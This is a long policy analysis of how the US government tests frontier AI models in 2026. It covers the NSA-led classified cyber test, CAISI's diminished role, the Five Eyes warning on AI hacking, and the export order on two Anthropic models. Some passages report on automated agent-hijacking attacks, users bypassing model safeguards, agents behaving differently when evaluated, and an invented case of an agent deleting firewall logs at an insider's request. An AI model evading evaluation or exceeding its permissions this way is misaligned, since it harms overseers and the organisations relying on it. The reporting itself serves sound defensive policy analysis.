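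The three had to consult the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director. An earlier draft did not mention NIST, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*. The final text does not name CAISI.

| Step | Who decides | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Design the classified test and set the threshold | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, after consulting others | Not applicable |
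| Designate a "covered frontier model" | The NSA's director, after consulting others | No |
| Give the government access for up to 30 days | The developer | Yes |
| Choose "trusted partners" for early access | The developer and the government together | Yes |
| Release the model to everyone | The developer | No licence needed under this section |

The test measures advanced cyber capabilities, and a model that reaches the threshold becomes a covered frontier model. Before designating one, the NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, other defence officials. The list includes nobody from the Commerce Department, so CAISI is not guaranteed a say in the decision, where its experience would be most useful. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

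Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that companies can decline the programme but not the label (quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, 2026). The order attaches no penalty to the label, but lawyers at Skadden expect that companies outside the programme may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*).

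The government can get access to a model up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", which can happen well before the public release. The order sets no length for the partners' period of access. Its stated reasons for involving them are secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and banks.

The order does not mention any foreign government or institute. It neither bars UK AISI from becoming a trusted partner nor requires anyone to consider it. Even if UK AISI were chosen, a participating developer might give the US government up to 30 days with a model before the British institute saw it. In 2024, the US and British institutes had worked together on the same unreleased models.

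Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing models. This limits what officials can do under that section but does not affect their other powers. For example, the June 12 export order on two Anthropic models relied on export law.

### What was in place after the deadline

On August 3, a White House official said the framework had been ready on time but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order makes the test secret but does not classify the framework. Still, the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

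The next day, officials went through the document with selected companies. The AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. Fortune (2026) reported that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while smaller developers had to guess which models it covered and who the trusted partners were.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) also found it unclear whether any foreign government, even an ally, could qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union's and Britain's own institutes could depend on the answer for access to new models. The European Union declined to comment and the British government did not reply to several requests, though either may have known more than it would say.

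One detail that became public is that the White House told developers the programme would not include open-weight models. On the same day, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the administration wanted the world to prefer American open-source AI (Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026)). Testing could have slowed that effort by delaying releases. Yet early testing would arguably be more valuable for open models, because a developer can withdraw or repair a closed model after release but cannot recall an open one.

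By late August, it was still uncertain whether the programme had begun. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference on August 27, "We want access to all the models," but did not say whether any company had supplied an unreleased one. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) pointed out that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy inside a government network or testing that network's defences. Only some of these would help the government learn much about an unreleased model.

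The framework had still not been published on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. But Cairncross's office declined to hand over key papers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

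### CAISI's position after the order

CAISI kept its formal role. By October 2026 it had been renamed CAISSI, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still described it as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing. However, no law sets out its responsibilities (Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*), so an administration can move them elsewhere without asking Congress.

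Chris Fall, the centre's director, who had announced the May agreements, resigned after three months in the post, and NIST's director took over temporarily, SC Media reported. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to transfer three senior officials to the White House. By November 8, the centre still had no permanent leader and its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

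This makes it harder for foreign institutes to know which agency to contact. UK AISI's memorandum is with the Commerce Department's centre, but the NSA has the power to designate models. Britain can approach the NSA through GCHQ, and Canada and Australia have similar links, but Kenya's institute has no comparable route. Moving the decisions to an intelligence agency therefore favours the Five Eyes, even though the order does not mention them.

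### Which results still become public

In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results for leading models. According to Gizmodo's summary, the instruction came amid growing concern that such models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, responded with a letter asking the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. Budd praised the NSA's expertise but argued that published findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's reports on Chinese models had helped businesses avoid unsafe ones.

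If the instruction was as broad as reported, it either did not last or had exceptions. On July 8, CAISI published a 21-page report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released three weeks earlier. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model's overall ability with GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025, and its cyber ability with Opus 4.6, from February 2026. By those comparisons, the Chinese model was about six months behind overall but only about four months behind in cyber ability. A government without access to secret American tests could use the report to learn roughly what attackers would soon be able to download.

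The joint British and American findings on Kimi K3 followed two weeks later. They included detailed results from the test on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software. The test gives partial credit for each stage of an attack. NIST reported that Kimi K3 scored 32%, and The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged about 76%.

The two July reports dealt with hacking, the same subject the June order made secret, and one revealed how well American models did. So the danger of a subject does not by itself decide whether CAISI publishes. Three other factors probably matter more.

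CAISI can download an open-weight model without promising its developer anything, so it has no confidentiality terms to respect. Keeping the results secret also achieves less, because any other government, and any criminal group with enough computing power, can run its own tests. If a score for an unreleased American model leaked, attackers could learn what capabilities are coming and competitors could learn how far ahead the company is.

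Under the AI Action Plan, NIST is to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of leading Chinese models, particularly of whether they censor answers or repeat Communist Party positions. In the March slides, NIST said CAISI's aims include tracking competition with China and shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI.

The published reports fit those aims. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, found that the Chinese models lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* estimated that a newer DeepSeek model was about eight months behind the frontier. NIST's report on Kimi K2 Thinking counted downloads and found that the model was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

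A political reason for publishing does not make the measurements wrong, and other institutes can check them by downloading the same models. But the published reports are a selected sample, so readers learn about weak safeguards in Chinese models and much less about those in unreleased American models, to which CAISI has better access. Because most of the models in the reports are both Chinese and open-weight, readers cannot tell from the reports which trait matters more in the decision to publish. A full public report on an American open-weight model would be more informative on this question.

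CAISI also still works openly on methods. ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, but later that month the centre asked for public comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", how much a model adds to what people can do (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). In October, Scale AI partnered with the centre to publish DualChem, a test of chemistry risks meant to help government agencies judge models (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). Other institutes can use work like this whether or not the US government shares a particular model's results.

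### What secrecy adds to a test

Keeping answers out of training data is a good reason to hide test tasks, but not to classify them. UK AISI used private tasks in 2024 and still published scores and short descriptions. In July 2026, NIST launched a platform that grades models on data reserved for the purpose (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). CAISI also borrows private tests from outside organisations under research agreements.

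Classification allows more realistic tests. Testers can copy the layout of a real military network, use unpatched software flaws and compare a model's attack with methods the NSA knows work. Public exercises can only approximate this. If a classified test shows that a model can break into a particular type of power station, publishing the tasks could give attackers a plan before operators fix the flaws.

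A similar argument applies to attacks on the models themselves. NIST warns in its slides that security tests often make models look more robust than they are against attackers who change their approach. CAISI therefore built a system that repeatedly alters attacks and keeps those that best hijack AI agents. Publishing the strongest attacks would help criminals as well as developers. But CAISI has released improved code for testing such hijacking, so it can share some tools while withholding the most dangerous attacks.

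Hiding the threshold is harder to justify, because developers can't plan for a threshold they don't know. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray noted that companies may not know in advance whether their models qualify, and that the criteria will not go through the public comment usual for federal standards. If the threshold were public, though, a developer could try to keep a model just below it, and the score might reveal something about what the NSA considers difficult. Foreign developers may also hesitate to give their models to an American spy agency, which could push the American and foreign AI industries apart.

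### Who can check a secret result

A test can be wrong even when everyone running it is competent. In the Network's first joint exercise, the teams needed to compare each other's code and logs to find out why their scores differed. If a single agency had run a secret version of the test, perhaps nobody would have noticed a problem.

American officials have elsewhere supported tests that outsiders can check. CAISI's draft guide to automated tests is meant to make results valid, transparent and reproducible. When the Network's members met in San Francisco in 2024, they also agreed that risk assessments should be transparent and reproducible, according to DataGuidance. Outsiders can neither examine nor reproduce a classified test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to rely on trust in institutions,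 rather than verifiable evidence, for such high-stakes work.

Supporters of the programme argue that a voluntary scheme now is better than a mandatory one that arrives years late, and that any early access is better than testing only after release, as summarised in The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. This is a fair defence of the programme, but it doesn't justify hiding so much of it. Officials could publish the test's general design, its error rate and how often a second team reached the same result without revealing any tasks.

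One TRAINS agency could repeat another's secret tests, and outside experts with clearances could inspect the methods, but such review requires enough people who are free to disagree. According to the Brennan Center, the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. CAISI's remaining staff answer to the White House. The NSA may therefore have few strong domestic reviewers for a test that it helped design and whose results its director acts on.

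An ally could do some of that checking. UK AISI has its own private cyber tasks, long experience with American models and staff who can hold clearances. It could test the same model without seeing the NSA's tasks and compare conclusions through an allied channel. But it would need access to the model, and that autumn the White House asked for a hold on British access.

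## The Five Eyes warning on advanced AI, June 2026

On June 22, 2026, leaders of six agencies from the Five Eyes countries released a three-page public warning about AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's cyber security director signed it twenty days after President Trump put the NSA in joint charge of a secret test of those abilities. The statement gave advice that anyone could follow, but the agencies published none of the evidence behind it.

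### Who signed and what they claimed

Six officials signed the warning (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026): Stephanie Crowe for Australia, Rajiv Gupta for Canada, Catriona Robinson for New Zealand, Richard Horne for Britain, and David Imbordino of the NSA and Nick Andersen of CISA for the United States. All except Andersen lead the defensive side of a signals intelligence agency, which intercepts foreign communications. No AI institute signed, although UK AISI and CAISI both test models' hacking skills. New Zealand, one of the five signatory countries, has no seat in the Network.

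The agencies' main claim is that the most advanced models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and will transform both attack and defence. They added that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They expect AI to help less skilled attackers, make attacks faster and more complex, and shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and its first use in an attack.

Defenders need the time between a flaw's announcement and the first working attack to repair their systems. Suppose a hospital installs software fixes once a month. If attackers take three weeks to turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack, the hospital is at risk for nine or ten days at most. If attackers can use an AI model to do this in a day, the hospital could be at risk for almost the whole month.

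The agencies did not specify what would happen within months, and journalists interpreted the forecast differently. Regan's CNN report, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, took it to mean that models able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses would soon exist. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took it to mean that the public would have broad access to advanced hacking models within the year, even if developers tried to restrict them. The agencies' wording fits both readings, although the first is about what the best model can do and the second is about how many people can use such models.

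### Familiar advice

The agencies asked organisations to disconnect systems that do not need to be exposed, install fixes faster, deal with software its maker no longer supports, tighten control over who can use critical systems, and rehearse for a break-in. They told boards to treat cyber security as a business risk and to make sure their protections would work in a real incident. They also urged defenders to use AI themselves, for example to find flaws earlier and spot unusual network behaviour.

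The agencies acknowledged that these actions "are not new". Solomon (2026) reports in *Change your cyber risk strategy to meet AI threats* that some experts called the advice too general and too late. Solomon quotes Ilia Kolochenko, who runs the security company ImmuniWeb, as saying the statement made sense but should have come out in late 2023.

The advice is old, but that is a minor problem, because an attacker with an AI model still needs a way in, and old software and weak passwords provide one. The lack of detail is a bigger problem. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney told CNN that small and medium-sized businesses that had underinvested in security would be "like sitting ducks". The statement would give a firm with one IT worker little help in deciding what to do first.

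### From secret findings to public wording

The statement gives no figures, describes no incidents, and names no models or attackers. CyberScoop noted that the agencies did not cite classified sources and that much of their reasoning matched what outside experts had been saying for months. Readers therefore can't tell whether the agencies had secret evidence of something worse or relied mostly on public tests.

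Member agencies have also published material separately. In a lecture at RUSI, a London defence think tank, Horne said Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Horne linked about three quarters of them to states and named Russia, China and Iran as threats. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, names Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

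The British centre has also been more precise about its confidence. In a 2025 assessment, reported in ADS's *Report warns AI threats increasing cyber risk* (2025), it judged that AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of cyber intrusions more effective. British intelligence analysts reserve that phrase for a probability of about 95% or more. The joint statement uses only the phrase "are anticipated", without giving a probability or identifying whose judgement it is.

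The agencies do not explain in the statement how they drafted it, but the secrecy rules suggest how they write such a text. An analyst starts with a classified finding and writes a version that leaves out how the agency learned it, much like the part of an intelligence report below a tearline. Under originator control, every agency that supplied information then has to consent to its release. All the signatories must also agree on the wording, so any of them can refuse to sign until the others soften a claim.

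If the NSA had intercepted messages showing that a criminal group used a particular model to build an attack within a day of a flaw's announcement, the agencies could still publish the June statement's sentence "AI is shortening the time between vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Network managers would learn from it to install fixes faster. The agencies would leave out the group, the model and the exact delay, because the criminals might learn from any of those details that somebody was reading their messages.

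The Australian PDF of the statement has both "prioritize" and "Prioritise", perhaps because people from several countries drafted it. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) has the same wording in American spelling, with a slightly different layout, so each government could apparently adjust the spelling but not the content.

The warning is more credible because six agencies signed it, though perhaps not by as much as it seems. The agencies exchange intelligence, so all six may have relied on the same report or model test. Without the sources, an outsider cannot tell whether each agency reached its own judgment or five of them accepted the sixth's.

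Secrecy does not fully explain why the agencies named no attackers in the AI warning. Earlier that month, the five countries' domestic intelligence agencies had publicly accused Chinese military intelligence of using job sites to recruit people with access to secrets, according to Bloomberg's *US, ‘Five Eyes’ Allies Warn of LinkedIn China Spying Threat* (2026), so the five governments can agree to name an adversary when they want to. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "ironic" coming from an alliance that spies on the world, according to *China points to irony behind Five Eyes' spy allegations* (2026) by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Andrew Garbarino, chair of the US House Homeland Security Committee, did connect the AI warning to China. He told CyberScoop that it supported what the committee had heard from industry, that China was months or even weeks from matching American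 AI.

### The guidance on AI agents

The same six agencies had published much more detailed advice about AI agents on May 1 (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, issued by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026), runs to almost 30 pages and sorts the risks into five groups: excessive permissions, poor design, unexpected behaviour, failures that spread between connected parts, and unclear accountability.

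The agencies explain the risks with invented cases. In one, a company lets an agent install security updates and gives it permission to change almost any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and also to "clean up the firewall logs", the records of traffic in and out of the network. The agent does both, although the insider is not on the team allowed to delete those records. The agencies' remedies include giving agents only the permissions they need and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs.

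A reader can judge this argument without a security clearance, because it depends on how permissions work. The agencies also cite public catalogues of attacks on AI systems. The June forecast depends more on what unreleased models can do and what adversaries are planning, so the agencies had more reason to withhold the evidence behind it.

The May guidance also warns that small changes in wording can alter the results of agent security tests, that the tests only partly reflect real conditions, and that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them. It recommends that evaluators share their findings across the field.

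In May, the agencies told organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but seven weeks later they urged organisations to build AI into their security operations. A company can follow both if its AI only looks for flaws and a person decides what to do about them. But an agent that can disconnect machines during an attack is not low-risk, and the June statement offers no guidance on that case.

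### How far the circle can widen

The May guidance ends with a reading list that includes earlier government documents on securing AI. One is *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which Britain's centre published in November 2023. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed it, including France, Germany, Japan, Nigeria and Singapore. Another document, by the G7's cyber security working group, covers "software bills of materials" for AI, which list a system's components. France, Germany, Italy and Japan belong to the G7 but not to the Five Eyes.

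Groups wider than the Five Eyes have also published findings closer to intelligence work. In September 2024, Britain and nine allies described hacking campaigns by a unit of Russian military intelligence, according to Silicon UK's *UK Underestimates Threat Of Cyber-Attacks, Says NCSC Head*. At least five of those allies were from outside the Five Eyes, since Britain has only four partners in it. By contrast, three American agencies acted alone on September 8, 2026, when they accused Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones (NSA (2026)).

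| Document | Governments behind it | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, November 2023 | 18 countries | Building AI systems securely |
| Notice on Russian hacking, September 2024 | Britain and nine allies | One military unit's attacks |
| G7 paper on AI components | The G7 | Listing what an AI system contains |
| Guidance on AI agents, May 2026 | The Five Eyes | Using agents safely |
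| Warning on advanced AI, June 2026 | The Five Eyes | Forecast and general advice |
| Notice on Chinese AI companies, September 2026 | United States | Copying of American models |

Habit and speed probably explain part of this pattern, since six agencies that talk constantly can approve a text faster than twenty. Sensitivity does not explain it. The guidance on agents contains little that France or Japan could not have seen, and four of the five countries worked with partners outside the alliance to write the Network's best-practice document on testing.

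The June warning would have been harder to open to other signatories. A country that has suffered Russian attacks can check an accusation against what it found on its own networks. To judge a forecast about AI, however, it needs access to the models or good tests of them. The five governments could have invited Germany or Japan to sign the finished text, but signatures from countries that hadn't seen the evidence would have added little beyond political support.

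### Responses outside the five

European institutions also issued warnings and plans. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, dated its formal warning June 25, three days after the Five Eyes statement. *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier AI models* (2026) is more specific than the Five Eyes statement about what current models can do. The board believes the leading models can carry out fully automated attacks on complex systems, from finding weaknesses to building the tools to exploit them.

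The European Commission followed on July 7 with an action plan for managing the risks and using AI in defence (*Kommission legt EU-Aktionsplan für Cybersicherheit und künstliche Intelligenz vor*, 2026). Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI, agreed with the Five Eyes about how soon the new attack capabilities would arrive, according to Myra Security's *Trending Topics Cybersecurity* (2026).

On July 20, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, published *A Mythos moment?* (2026). The bulletin argues that the balance of costs may favour attackers and that the medium-term risk depends on who gets the best tools, who has the computing power to run them, and what people stand to gain. Readers can dispute each step of that argument more easily than they can dispute the Five Eyes forecast.

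Opinions in Europe differed before the statement. On June 1, an analyst at CERT.at (2026), Austria's national cyber incident response team, called Mythos a "genius PR stunt" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. But the analyst also thought that models had improved significantly since 2025 and that other developers' best models were at a similar level. The analyst therefore accepted much of what the Five Eyes agencies would say three weeks later.

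Germany's AI industry association was more worried about access. In a letter of May 7, *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität*, Rothe, Abbou and colleagues (2026) wrote that Europe had no access to models such as Mythos and no reliable picture of their abilities. The BSI had been in contact with Anthropic about Mythos since at least April, according to *Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026), but such contact is not the same as testing the model. The association has a stake in this because it wants public money for European AI.

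### What outsiders can check

The German association cited a result published by UK AISI, which found that Mythos had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. UK AISI also publishes broader findings from its tests of more than 30 systems because, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, governments, industry and the public need "clear, evidence-based insights" into where the technology is going.

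Outsiders can use such results to check part of the June warning. Kimi K3, the downloadable Chinese model that the British and American institutes tested in July, appears to have completed the same attack once. UK AISI had found this ability in a restricted American model in April, and roughly three months later it was about to become available to everyone. By this measure, the agencies were right to speak of months, at least for poorly defended networks.

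Readers still have to trust the agencies' claim that adversaries "are already using AI to move faster and more effectively". The agencies could support it without exposing a source, for instance by publishing how many incidents involved AI and how quickly attackers typically exploited newly announced flaws. Horne's infrastructure figures show that at least one agency is willing to release totals.

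Outsiders also need access to the models themselves if they are to follow the advice on defending with AI. New Zealand's NCSC's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) states that the centre was "accessing frontier AI models" and working with their providers, without naming any. Yet ten days before the joint statement, the US government had ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including those from the other four Five Eyes countries, from using its two most advanced models.

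## The American export order on two Anthropic models, June 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share an underlying model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was open to the general public. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations. Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement lasted 18 days and applied to British officials with security clearances just as it did to Chinese engineers.

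### From launch to withdrawal

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and said customers could still use its other models.

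The order followed reports that users could bypass the models' safeguards, and UK AISI had publicly reported progress toward doing so. Press accounts traced the order to a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials. Semafor instead attributed the order to suspected access to Mythos by a China-linked group, according to the news aggregator Feedbagel's *Trump administration blocks allies from accessing Anthropic's advanced AI model Mythos*.

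Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, would not confirm or deny the Amazon story when members of Congress asked about it in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks.

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to the organisations on a list attached to a second letter. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports more than 100 of them, all American companies or federal agencies. The letter also exempted the foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic from the licence requirement, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). British government testers in London therefore could not use Mythos 5 in late June, although British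 engineers at approved American companies could.

Lutnick withdrew the rest of the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

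| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Allied governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | Open to the public | Selected organisations | Could use Fable 5; needed Anthropic's agreement for Mythos 5 |
| June 12 to 26 | Off for all customers | Off for all customers | Needed an American licence for either |
| June 26 to 30 | Off for all customers | Back for listed US organisations | Still needed a licence for either |
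| From July 1 | Open to the public | Selected organisations | Could use Fable 5; had to negotiate for Mythos 5 |

### How one letter created a licence requirement

The Commerce Department usually controls exports by publishing rules that apply to every company. But it can also require a single company to get a licence for particular exports by sending it an "is informed" letter. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Kessler told Congress that such a letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

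The department had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The earlier letters typically dealt with specific customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but the June letter covered every foreign national in the world.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. The other was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a worldwide licence requirement based on these grounds as unprecedented.

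The deemed-export rule extended the requirement to foreign nationals inside the United States, whatever their employer or security clearance. It applied to a Canadian official visiting Washington and to a French researcher on a work visa at Anthropic's headquarters. Lutnick could have exempted the Five Eyes in the letter but did not. The AUKUS exemption covers only military items, so it did not help Britain or Australia.

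### The dispute over whether using a model is an export

People who use Fable 5 over the internet send requests to Anthropic's servers and receive answers, but they don't receive the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this exchange as a release of controlled technology is a considerable stretch. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to regulate it.

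The department had at least two possible responses. One is that access could let a foreign company copy some of the technology by training a rival model on a large number of the original model's outputs. The essay in the Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the rules do not treat giving someone the finished program as a deemed export. Rozenshtein also raised the possibility that some outputs are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That would justify controls on dangerous outputs more easily than a ban on all use.

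An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never rule on that argument.

The answer affects joint testing. Under the older interpretation, UK AISI could test an American model on a server in the United States without an export licence, even if it would need one to receive the weights. Under the interpretation behind the June letter, the US government could require a licence for both. Institutes could then no longer avoid export law by leaving the model with its developer, the arrangement most likely to reassure developers.

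### What foreign institutes lost

UK AISI had finished its pre-release tests before the order. On June 16, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before their launch, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister said the models were now unavailable worldwide and that Britain was in touch with the US government, but did not say whether the institute still had any access.

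As foreign nationals under the order, the institute's British staff would have needed a licence. They could still study the results they had recorded, but without the models they could not repeat a test or check whether Anthropic had fixed a weakness. The Americans probably lost something too, since few outside teams knew these safeguards as well as the institute did.

The European Union had less to rely on. On June 1, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join Project Glasswing. Anthropic had started this programme in April to let selected organisations use Mythos Preview, an earlier model, to find and repair flaws in their systems. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reported that Commission officials had travelled to San Francisco in late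 May to negotiate. But Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides were still working out how to keep the model secure.

ENISA most likely lost an offer of access rather than a model it was already using, though accounts differ. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists it with NATO among the bodies that had gained access and were then cut off, but also describes it as still in talks a few days before the order. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The order was in force for only 18 days of that wait, and negotiations over terms probably took up much of the rest.

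Australia may have lost less. Its government had received access to Mythos Preview shortly before the order, according to *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026), an article on MP Kate Chaney's website. Lutnick's letter named only the two newer models, so Australian officials could probably continue to use Mythos Preview.

Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that even some American testers, analysts at the NSA, could no longer use Mythos 5. The licence requirement did not apply to American officials, so their loss of access was presumably a side effect of Anthropic's wider shutdown.

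### Allied requests for an exemption

The British government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to exempt British users. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of this, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. An official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical", in a story that appears on the blog Awesome Capital as *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026).

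A practical reason to refuse Britain a general exemption was that it would have been hard to apply if Anthropic could not tell a British customer from a Chinese one. But an exemption for a single institute with a few known users was still possible. The June 26 list showed that the department could clear organisations by name, and it chose only American ones.

The refusal also went against a common expectation about the Five Eyes, because it left Britain with no more access in June than most European countries had. In *Europe 2031*, a scenario described by the New Statesman (2026), the United States gives its allies different levels of access to AI. Britain is in the top group because it belongs to the Five Eyes, and most European countries are in the second.

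British politicians treated the order as a warning about dependence. Tom Tugendhat, a Member of Parliament, said dozens of hospitals and companies had lost a tool they were using for vital research. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said AI capability was now "the central question for our national security and defence". The French party leaders Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau urged Europeans to support domestic developers such as Mistral. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners".

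### The G7 and "trusted partners"

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from June 15 to 17. At the opening dinner, several delegates spoke to Lutnick about a scheme to give a limited number of "trusted partners" access to the leading American models. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cited a diplomat who said these partners could be countries or companies.

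If the partners were countries, France could probably choose its own AI institute to test a model, but if they were companies, the Americans could approve a French bank and leave the institute out. Either way, access alone would not entitle a partner to see American test results.

French President Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if the United States might shut it off at any moment. He expected progress on access within weeks, according to *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026). In their joint statement, the leaders instructed finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how advanced AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Diplomats had not expected an announcement on the scheme.

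American officials also used "trusted partners" without promising allies anything. In the June 2 executive order, the phrase meant whichever organisations a developer and the government chose for early access. In Lutnick's letter of June 26, it meant the American organisations on the list. So when a French diplomat and an American official both spoke of trusted partners, they could easily have meant different groups.

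City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that administration officials had indicated they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone than for one country. The administration lifted them for everyone on June 30, which made the scheme less urgent but did not guarantee any ally future access. On July 1, Regnier said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about Mythos and could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Omran Sharaf, an official from the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should help set such controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

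### The government's reasons and its critics

An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* that the government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, presented the order as a last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety.

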